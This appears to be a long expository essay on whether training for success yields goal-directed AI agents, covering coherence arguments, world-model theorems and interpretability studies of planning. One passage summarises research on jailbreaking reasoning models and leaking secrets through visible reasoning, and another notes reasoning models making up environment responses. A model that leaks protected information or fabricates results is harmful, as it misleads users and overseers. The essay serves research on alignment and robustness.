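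KataGo deliberated before every move, but it didn't learn from its defeats. A person who lost several games to the same trick would probably start to avoid it, and Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to teach novices to defend against the ring. In this sense a program that searches can be as fixed as one that plays by habit, because it will keep losing to the same trick until someone retrains it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They suggest that a program might do better if it could update itself during play while an opponent was still learning how to beat it.

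The attackers had an unusual advantage, since they could practise on an exact copy of their opponent as often as they liked. The danger is therefore greater for a system sold to millions of customers, any of whom can study it, than for one that few outsiders can use.

### Attacks on models that reason

Language models face a similar danger from users who look for prompts that make the models break their rules. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer before answering. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation, with important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most when a model was already robust or when the attack resembled its training data,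 which fits the pattern in Go.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that thinking longer could also make smaller open models more robust, but only if the attacker couldn't read their reasoning. When the attacker could read it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. For example, a model keeping a password secret might write it down while considering whether to reveal it. If each step of reasoning had a 0.1% chance of containing the password, 100 steps would leak it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63%. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk, but Wu and Xiang warn that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning, and that models which use other software while reasoning can still be vulnerable.

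## Does selecting for success produce agents?

Training selected KataGo for winning at Go and produced a superhuman player that misjudged rings of stones. Selection ensures good results only in the kinds of situations it tests. What a system does elsewhere depends on how it gets its results, so it matters whether selection tends to produce agent structure or just behaviour that looks agent-like. Suppose a company trains a network to route parcels and keeps whichever version delivers the most on time. The company never asks for a goal, a world model or a search over actions, but there are several arguments that it may get them anyway.

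### Preferences that go round in a circle

One argument is that a capable system must have consistent preferences, and will therefore act as if it were pursuing a goal. The case for consistency usually starts with a *money pump*, a series of trades that drains an inconsistent agent of money. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, but could instead take an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000.

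The academic therefore pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to swap back to the full one. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

An academic who knew the dean's plan could avoid this by reasoning backwards. Taking the associate post would lead to the last trade, which would leave them with their original job and less money. They would prefer the assistant post to that, so they would stop after the first trade, having paid $20 for something they wanted.

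Gustafsson answers with a sequence that also works on people who plan ahead. The dean first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post for free. If they refuse that too, they can choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. The academic knows they would take the assistant post at the end. The second offer would therefore be a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate post. So the first offer is a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, and they pay. They could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing the first two offers and choosing it at the end. In a longer version of the sequence, they pay more than $1 million.

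Avoiding circles is only part of what the argument demands. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences obey a few axioms, it acts as if it were maximising *expected utility*:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,U(a, s)$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to a state of the world *s*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is how much it values the result of action *a* in that state. One common version has four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to be able to rank any two options. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the academic's. Independence means that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Continuity means that the agent will accept some small enough risk of disaster to get a better prize.

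Gustafsson finds money pumps against people who violate the first three axioms, but not quite against those who violate continuity, because their choices can look odd without guaranteeing a loss. For example, someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and also a penny to avoid a chance a thousand times smaller.

The argument for completeness is also disputed. Suppose an academic can't rank a job in Paris against one in Tokyo, and still can't when the Paris job pays $20 less. They might swap the better-paid Paris job for Tokyo, then swap Tokyo for the worse-paid Paris job, leaving them $20 worse off. They could avoid this by remembering what they had given up and never accepting anything worse. Gustafsson's argument rules out this strategy because it assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. In *There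 are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that money pumps, unlike theorems, rely on substantive assumptions, and that the money pump for completeness needs an assumption that is probably false.

### What consistency leaves open

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AI. His essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses an example of circular preferences among pizzas to explain why one might expect a sufficiently advanced AI to reason with probabilities and expected utility. Many readers concluded that advanced AI would therefore be goal-directed.

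Rohin Shah replied that this doesn't follow, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. Take a robot that just twitches on the floor. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot does } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot gets the highest possible score at every step by following its pattern. (Strictly, the score must also stay at zero after any departure from the pattern, or the robot might do better by breaking it once to earn more later.) Nobody can money-pump the robot, because it has no interest in trades. So we can't infer anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility, unless we also know what sort of thing it values.

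Even the academic who makes all three trades could have consistent preferences if they enjoy collecting contracts, just as someone can consistently pay to go to Paris and then pay again to come home. Gustafsson rules out this explanation by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. But that rule is about what rational agents may care about, and training could produce a system with very strange preferences that break it.

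Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* says that a superintelligent AI would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because of economic efficiency. Shah argues that this is a prediction about what people will build, and that they might find another way to get the same efficiency.

Yudkowsky has answered that training usually grades later outcomes, so strategies that go in circles score badly. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to be goal-directed, but it depends on the grading rather than on consistency itself. In a pretend stock market, most pupils might only want the price to read 666, while a few trade for profit. The majority will leave easy profits for the few, and no theorem shows that they are making a mistake. But they will soon run out of money, and the pupils who trade for profit will then set the prices. Selection can favour consistent pursuit of an outcome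 that few competitors cared about, provided they need that outcome to keep competing.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that consistency could make some behaviour much more likely, even though Shah's argument shows that it never rules any behaviour out. An outsider can always invent preferences that fit what a system does. But if the system's real preferences conflict with one another, it may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or a more consistent competitor may replace it.

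In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the extra classes. The assistant might be following a peculiar but consistent taste, such as a love of agreeing to things. But if it only wanted the user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

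Grace expects such corrections to leave a system with goals much like its original ones, but with less conflict between them. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve rather than acquire an unrelated goal, such as twitching. An inconsistent system wastes effort undoing its own work, like a company that keeps changing its chief executive and strategy, so greater consistency would usually make a system better at pursuing its goals.

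Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary of the debate published the same year, likewise finds some pressure only if a system is already at least slightly goal-directed.

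The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that the pressure is strong enough to make AI fully consistent. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can go round in circles. Suppose three directors rank three plans like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

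On a board of three, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol choose Z over X. In theory, someone could money-pump the board, but voting has other benefits and few outsiders are in a position to try.

A money pump does harm only if somebody knows the victim's preferences and has the means to exploit them. In practice, people take advantage of others mostly through threats, lies and better information, which also work on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Checking every choice against every other for consistency takes an impossible amount of computation in any detailed model of the world, and a developer could instead put the effort into making the system better at its job. Bales expects AI to approximate consistency in situations that come up often or where exploitation is a real danger. That is plausible, but it is little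 help in predicting what AI will do in untested situations, where predictions would be most useful.

### Planning to plan better

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, who work on AI safety, start from resources instead of consistency. For almost any goal, a good plan often begins by putting the planner in a better position to plan, which they call "plan to plan better". Someone walking towards a door while reading their phone looks up to see where the handle is. A firm that wants to cure a disease first raises money, hires scientists and gathers data. Kokotajlo compares an agent, which uses knowledge, money and power to get more of them, to a fire, which uses heat and fuel to make more heat and so ignites more fuel.

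Kokotajlo suggested that selection would lead towards such agents through six levels of increasingly powerful algorithms. The examples in this table show how a creature at each level might choose where to fish.

| Level | How it chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does what worked for its ancestors | Swims towards warm water by instinct |
| 2 | Does what has worked for it | Returns to a place where it caught fish |
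| 3 | Does what worked for others like it | Goes where successful fishers go |
| 4 | Does what works in its imagination | Predicts where the tide will take the fish and compares several places |
| 5 | Learns from experience how to think | Finds that predicting the tide is worthwhile only on windy days |
| 6 | Learns ways of thinking from others or by imagining them | Copies a neighbour's method of predicting tides, or works out in advance that a new method will do better |

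Levels 1 to 3 rely on responses that have worked before. Level 4 is deliberation, and the levels above it apply learning to deliberation itself. Each level takes more computation but handles more kinds of situations, so a sensible creature switches between them. A person may need to think about brushing their teeth the first few times, and after that can do it without deliberating. Kokotajlo conjectures that as selection requires faster learning and higher scores in a wider range of environments, the winners come from higher levels.

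The winners would also tend to spend most of their time accumulating resources, whatever their goals, and turn to those goals at the end. Kokotajlo compares an agent to a lorry, whose cargo is dead weight for most of the journey.

Gathering resources before pursuing a goal helps only if the growth outweighs the risk of loss and there is enough time. Suppose an agent has £100 and can either spend it on its goal now or reinvest it for 20 rounds at 10% a round. Reinvesting gives it £673 to spend. If each round carries a 5% chance of losing everything, the average falls to about £241, which is still better than spending the money now. If the chance is 10%, the average is only £82. A system rewarded in training only for what it achieves in the next minute gains little from gathering resources, however well it can plan.

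Something can also accumulate resources without planning. A weed, for example, gathers light and water, spreads its seeds and takes over a garden. Kokotajlo accepts that some feedback loops of this kind have no planner, and that an imitator can do almost as well as a planner where there are good examples to copy. But he claims that the largest loops tend to have planners directing them.

The claim fits the history of human industry, but higher levels don't always do better than lower ones. Dividing an investor's money equally did as well as careful optimisation, and a fish with a second to escape does better with a reflex. Kokotajlo describes the argument as an empirical claim about our world that would be false in some possible worlds, just as conveyor belts could be cheaper than cars in some worlds. He also says that it includes "nothing like a proof or decisive empirical study".

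### Could a giant table do the same job?

A proof would have to connect behaviour to structure. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and the researcher John Wentworth later described the sort of theorem that might answer the question. Alex Altair and colleagues have tried to turn the question into a precise conjecture, which they call the *agent structure problem*.

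They imagine running every policy in some large collection in every environment of some varied class, then discarding the policies that score below a threshold. They want to know how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. The environments have to vary enough to make the test hard. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy could always reach the exit without any planning by keeping one hand on the left-hand wall.

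The standard counterexample is a *lookup table*, which lists every possible history of observations next to the action to take. A table can reproduce any policy that always reacts the same way to the same history, over any fixed number of steps. A table copied from the best planner would therefore get the same score as the planner, even though it only looks up the row for the current history and does not search for or compare alternatives.

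Such a table would need a row for every possible history. If a system can make 10 possible observations at each step and runs for 20 steps, that is 10²⁰ rows. At one byte per row, the table would fill 100 million one-terabyte disks. A neural network with a trillion weights would have only one weight for every hundred million rows. Ten more steps would make the table ten billion times as long, whereas a program that computes its answers can stay the same length however long it runs. A limit on size therefore rules out the table but still allows the planner.

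*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, written during a fellowship that Altair ran, calculates how large the smallest possible table is, even if its author compresses the entries as efficiently as possible. With *M* entries, of which the *i*-th distinct one appears *m*ᵢ times, the entries take up at least

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log_2 \frac{m_i}{M}$$

bits. Suppose a sealed box gives correct answers to 1,000 different questions, and no question or answer appears twice. The table then needs 2,000 entries of about 11 bits each, or nearly 22,000 bits in all. If the program in the box is only 20,000 bits long, it can't be a table of this kind. The real minimum is higher, because the table also needs some code to search and decode its entries.

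This result rules out one structure but doesn't show which structure the box has, and the post calls it a "very weak" theorem of its kind. The box might compute part of the answer and look up the rest, as most real software does. For example, to find the square of a number's last digit, a program could compute the last digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows.

A program can also be short without being an agent. Chapman's tiny Blockhead circuit copies stacks of blocks without predicting the result of any move, and the rule for mazes is even shorter. So a size limit pushes a system towards using the patterns in its environment, and search is only one way to do that. Hubinger and colleagues' model suggests that search may be the best way if the environment is varied enough, but the model leaves out shared patterns.

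Garrabrant suggested that the structure might also lie in a system's history. Some *Sphex* wasps repeat the same routine whenever they meet the same stimulus, and evolution did whatever search produced that routine. Similarly, someone who found a working lookup table of 10²⁰ rows could be fairly sure that something had computed them. Including history makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, because we can no longer infer from it whether the system itself has a goal or does any search.

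Altair and colleagues hope for a result of the form

$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(t, \delta, n)$$

Here struct(*π*) measures how much agent structure a policy has, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The gap *ε* depends on how long the test runs (*t*), how far the policy falls short of the best possible score (*δ*) and how long its program is (*n*). Ideally, *ε* would shrink to zero as the test got longer and the shortfall disappeared. If *ε* is 1, the statement is trivially true.

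No one has proved a useful version of the claim that selecting for success produces agents. Altair and colleagues say they don't yet have even a conjecture, because they haven't defined a measure of agent structure or settled which environments to include. A whole family of policies might score perfectly without any agent structure. The limit on program size is also hard to set, because if it is too low, no policy can do well.

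### What long goals reveal about a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a narrower claim in *General agents contain world models*. Under certain assumptions, a system must learn how its environment works to succeed at many long tasks. Rodney Brooks's case against internal models had implied otherwise.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability, *P*. The agent can always see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

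The agent also receives a goal, which can be a chain of subgoals to achieve in order or a choice between several such chains. A repair robot might have to either carry out ten steps to fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible policy, where *δ* is its failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

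Theorem 1 in the paper states that anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses can work out an estimate of every *P*, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.5, the failure rate is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the maximum error is the square root of 0.5/90, or about 0.075, so the estimate must lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. The table gives the maximum error for other depths, and for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy.

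| Depth of goals | Maximum error, failure rate 0.1 | Maximum error, failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that fails most of the time must contain accurate information if it can handle long enough goals, but it can still lack accurate information about rare events. If an event's probability *P* is 0.001, the maximum error for goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability.

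The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens half the time when a robot pushes it. The robot's goal is to do one of two things:

- start by stepping left, and then have the door open on at most *k* of the next 50 pushes
- start by stepping right, and then have it open on more than *k* of them.

The robot has to commit with its first step. If *k* is 10, it should step right, because the door will almost certainly open more than ten times. If *k* is 40, it should step left. A competent robot switches from right to left at some value of *k* in between, and we can use that value to estimate how often the door opens.

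A perfect robot switches from stepping right to stepping left when *k* rises from 24 to 25. With *k* at 24, stepping right succeeds 55.6% of the time and stepping left 44.4%, and with *k* at 25 the figures are reversed. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same place, because 44.4% is less than nine-tenths of 55.6%. An observer who tries every value of *k* can therefore estimate the door's probability as 25/50, or 0.5, which is the true value. The theorem guarantees less accuracy because its formula is a general bound. Each push adds two subgoals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for what happens next, so 50 pushes plus the first step give a depth of 101. The robot can make all 50 pushes because we assume it can always get back to the door.

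The observer needs only about *n* goals of this kind for each probability, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The environment was tiny, but the result suggests that the conclusion doesn't require agents to be unrealistically competent.

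### Short-sighted agents and hidden states

Selecting for success at long chains of steps requires a world model, but selecting for success at single steps does not. Theorem 2 in the paper shows that even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the value of any *P* if it pursues only immediate outcomes. Suppose a robot has one chance to open a door and can press either of two buttons. By pressing the better one, it shows which button is more likely to work, but the chances could be 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

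In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) relaxed two of the assumptions. An agent that chooses partly at random must also contain the information, provided its failure rate is below one half. If the rate is one half or higher, the agent could toss a coin to decide every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. The robot chooses between having a door open once and having it stay shut on *s* pushes in a row. If the door opens 20% of the time, it has a 21% chance of staying shut seven times in a row and a 17% chance of staying shut eight times in a row. A perfect robot therefore chooses the door staying shut when *s* is 7 and the door opening once when *s* is 8. Those two choices alone show that the door's chance of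 opening is between about 18.8% and 20.4%.

The proof also covers agents that can't see the whole state of their environment, but in a rather artificial way. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to what really happens and there is no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It may never know that it has achieved a goal, but to choose the right first step, it still has to reflect the door's true probability. Cifuentes points out that the agent would not need this information if the goals referred only to what it could observe, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Real goals often have deadlines and depend on what someone can check, so it is less clear that the result holds for them.

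### Information without search

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses that information to search. A lookup table could list the right first step for every value of *k* without ever predicting anything, and an observer could recover the door's probability from it as easily as from a planner.

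A size limit would rule out that table in a large environment, but the two results together don't prove agent structure, because a compact system might store good responses to many kinds of goal and apply them to similar new cases. Richens and colleagues give this as one way humans handle unfamiliar tasks without deliberating.

The theorem also doesn't explain where goals come from. It assumes a system that competently pursues whatever goal it is given, and shows what else must be true of that system. A navigation service that finds good routes to any address must contain a lot of information about roads, but it doesn't need any preference about where people go. So selecting for success at many long tasks favours world models more clearly than it favours lasting goals.

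The parcel company can therefore expect its network to learn a good deal about traffic, weather and customers if the work involves long and varied chains of steps. The network may or may not also compare possible routes before choosing one. Two networks could make the same choices in every test, one by searching and the other by using stored responses, so the company would have to look inside them to tell which one searches.

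## What do trained AI systems contain?

Researchers have looked inside a few trained networks to see whether they compare possible actions before choosing one. The clearest case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a warehouse. People have to plan ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push, such as one into a corner, can make the level impossible. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), standard networks solved fewer than 60% of the levels even after a billion steps of training.

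Those networks were *model-free*, meaning their designers gave them no world model or search procedure. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) got much better results from a different model-free design. Their network did well on new levels and played better when it had extra time before moving, as a planner would. But a network with an elaborate set of habits might also behave this way, so the result didn't establish whether the network was planning.

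### A plan inside a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network of the same kind. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, which are simple formulas that estimate a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted whether the player would later step onto a given square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe read 32 numbers and gave one of five answers (up, down, left, right or never), so it needed only 160 weights. These probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly, so the network itself must have computed much of the prediction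 of its future moves.

Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network started with an obvious route, then switched to a longer one because the first was blocked.

The network might form a plan without acting on it, so the researchers also tried changing the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They altered the network's internal numbers to represent "never go here" along the short route and to point towards the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these changes with random changes of a similar size, over 200 levels of each type.

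| Change | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random changes varied a lot in their effect but were much less successful on average. This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plan the probes detect.

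Bush and colleagues gave the network extra thinking time by making it stand still for five steps, which let it update its internal numbers another 15 times before acting. Its internal plan then predicted its later actions more accurately. Among copies of the network saved during training, those with clearer internal plans tended to solve more additional levels when given the extra time. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

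Selecting for success at Sokoban therefore produced a search that nobody had programmed. The network's design probably helped, since it repeatedly updates a memory laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a more ordinary design, and in a network playing a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

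### Looking ahead without a tree search

The chess engine Leela uses a tree search, but its network can also suggest a move without one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network itself does some looking ahead. In positions where Leela finds a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. Changing those numbers for the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. Some of its *attention heads*, which carry information between squares, linked the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

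Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves, so their results show that the network can look ahead but not how often it does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that its look-ahead varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concluded that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

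These results make built-in behaviour harder to distinguish from deliberation. In some positions, the first suggestion from Leela's network involves a short calculation about the moves to come, even though Leela appears to be using a stored response when it plays that suggestion.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, so it might compose a poem by improvising each line and looking for a rhyme when it reaches the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with planning, in which the model picks the rhyming word first and then chooses words that lead up to it.

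In a 2025 study published in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. They approximated the model with a more readable network whose components, called *features*, each tend to respond to one concept. They gave the model a line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which rhyme with "grab it", became active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

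Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end with "habit" instead, and it changed the words before the rhyme to fit. The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. In one poem, the second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some plans or because the model doesn't always plan ahead.

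Newer studies have tested open models, with mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if something inside it causes it both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that prepare for that word. In a simple test, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next.

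Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (weights). The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a". In the larger models, switching off features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

Rhyming couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it up to about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhyme successfully about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. These models mostly met the first condition for planning but not the second.

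Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about planning after testing 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They showed each model the second line of a couplet it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to fill in the missing word. If the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end of the line, the earlier words should give little hint of it. All the models restored a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. Pushing a model towards a different answer to a question also changed how often it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer. Maar and colleagues call such planning universal from 1 billion parameters up, though weaker in small models. Much of the disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen comes from the tests, because a model can lean slightly towards the right article and still usually choose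 the wrong one.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* why probes alone can mislead. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced each model's internal state at the line break with its state from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, so the information was there but the models weren't using it. Both relied throughout on the last word of the first line, which a model could also do if it were improvising. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is the largest.

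Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" by predicting "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from the words it generated, so this training may reward planning more. This fits the theorem that success at long tasks requires a world model while success at single steps does not. These experiments also cover only plans that are a few words long and never written down. A model that reasons in text can write out a much longer plan.

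### A lookup table made of small programs

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong (March 2026), proposes that language models can be very capable without an agent's structure. In 2019, its author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control. The post tries to explain why they didn't seem to do so.

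It suggests that a model contains an enormous number of *circuits*, each a short calculation no deeper than the network itself. The model selects a circuit that suits the text so far, and that circuit's output becomes part of the input for the next circuit. A limit on the model's size rules out an ordinary lookup table but not this arrangement, because one circuit can handle many histories and different circuits can share the same weights.

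Some of what researchers have found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this description. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the answer, separately uses a stored rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and combines the two results to get 95. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identifies Texas and then Austin. When Anthropic researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". Each step is simple, but the model can combine steps. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings from this field count against the view that language models rely only on superficial statistics. The circuit theory doesn't depend on that view, because a short calculation can capture a real connection.

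A system that searches should behave differently from one that selects circuits. A good search would use the details of each failed attempt to rule out similar ones. The post says that models facing a hard problem often try one strategy after another and make little use of those details. Extra time should also help a search consider more options, as it did in Sokoban, but it would not improve a stored response.

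Unfamiliar tasks offer another test. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a related proposal, holds that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data included sufficiently similar ones. If so, the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than a person's. One example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. A system that relies on stored responses to chess positions should play chmess much worse than chess, while one that searches using the rules should play it almost as well, provided it understands the new rules. The theory is hard to test because researchers must decide in advance which tasks count as similar. Otherwise, it can explain any success by pointing to some resemblance.

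The strongest objection is that many shallow steps can add up to a search. In the Sokoban network, the plan spreads over the board through repeated updates of the same kind. A language model can do something similar by writing out its reasoning, and the post's author accepts that long chains of reasoning might make the whole theory irrelevant. The author thinks general search is difficult this way because the model passes information through one token at a time, at about ten bits each. But as commenters pointed out, a model can also read many of the internal states it computed for earlier tokens, which hold far more than ten bits. We therefore can't determine whether a model as a whole searches just by finding shallow circuits inside it.

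### Using abilities in pursuit of a goal

A system can be able to plan and still make little effort to reach the goal it has been given. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing how well a model does with how well it could do if it used all its relevant abilities:

$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R^{*} - R_0}$$

Here *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random and *R*\* is the estimated result if the model used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, even if they are poor, and a score of 0 means it does no better than acting at random.

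In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair about 17.5. Suppose a model's measuring ability is good enough that it could average 17 centimetres, but it takes too few measurements and averages only 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair, 1.5 centimetres, divided by the 2 centimetres it could have gained, or 0.75.

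Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks, and used separate tests to estimate each model's abilities. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. The best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close but seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that required measuring. Models typically measured a block carefully when that was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was only the first step in building a tower. Encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

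The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests they reflect something about the models. But the scores depend on the researchers having identified the right abilities, and combining two abilities may be harder for a model than using either alone. The tests date from spring 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how persistently the agents of late 2026 pursue their goals.

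### Preferences that become more consistent

Another way to study models' goals is through their stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes in a wide range of scenarios, then checked whether a single utility function could explain the choices. The fit was better for more capable models, and the researchers concluded that models develop increasingly coherent values.

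Unlike the utility function that fits Shah's twitching robot, this one has to assign values to outcomes and account for many choices between them. If a model chose at random, its choices would soon fit no such function. There are eight ways to choose between the pairs among any three outcomes, and two of them are circular (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A), so random choices would be circular a quarter of the time.

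Consistent answers don't show that a model will act on them. A model could have learned from its training text which outcomes people usually prefer, and report those preferences accurately without trying to bring any of those outcomes about. The results are better evidence that a model evaluates outcomes in an organised way than that it has a goal guiding its behaviour.

### Systematic and erratic mistakes

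Mistakes can also reveal a goal. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, whereas one that loses track of what it is doing should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula:

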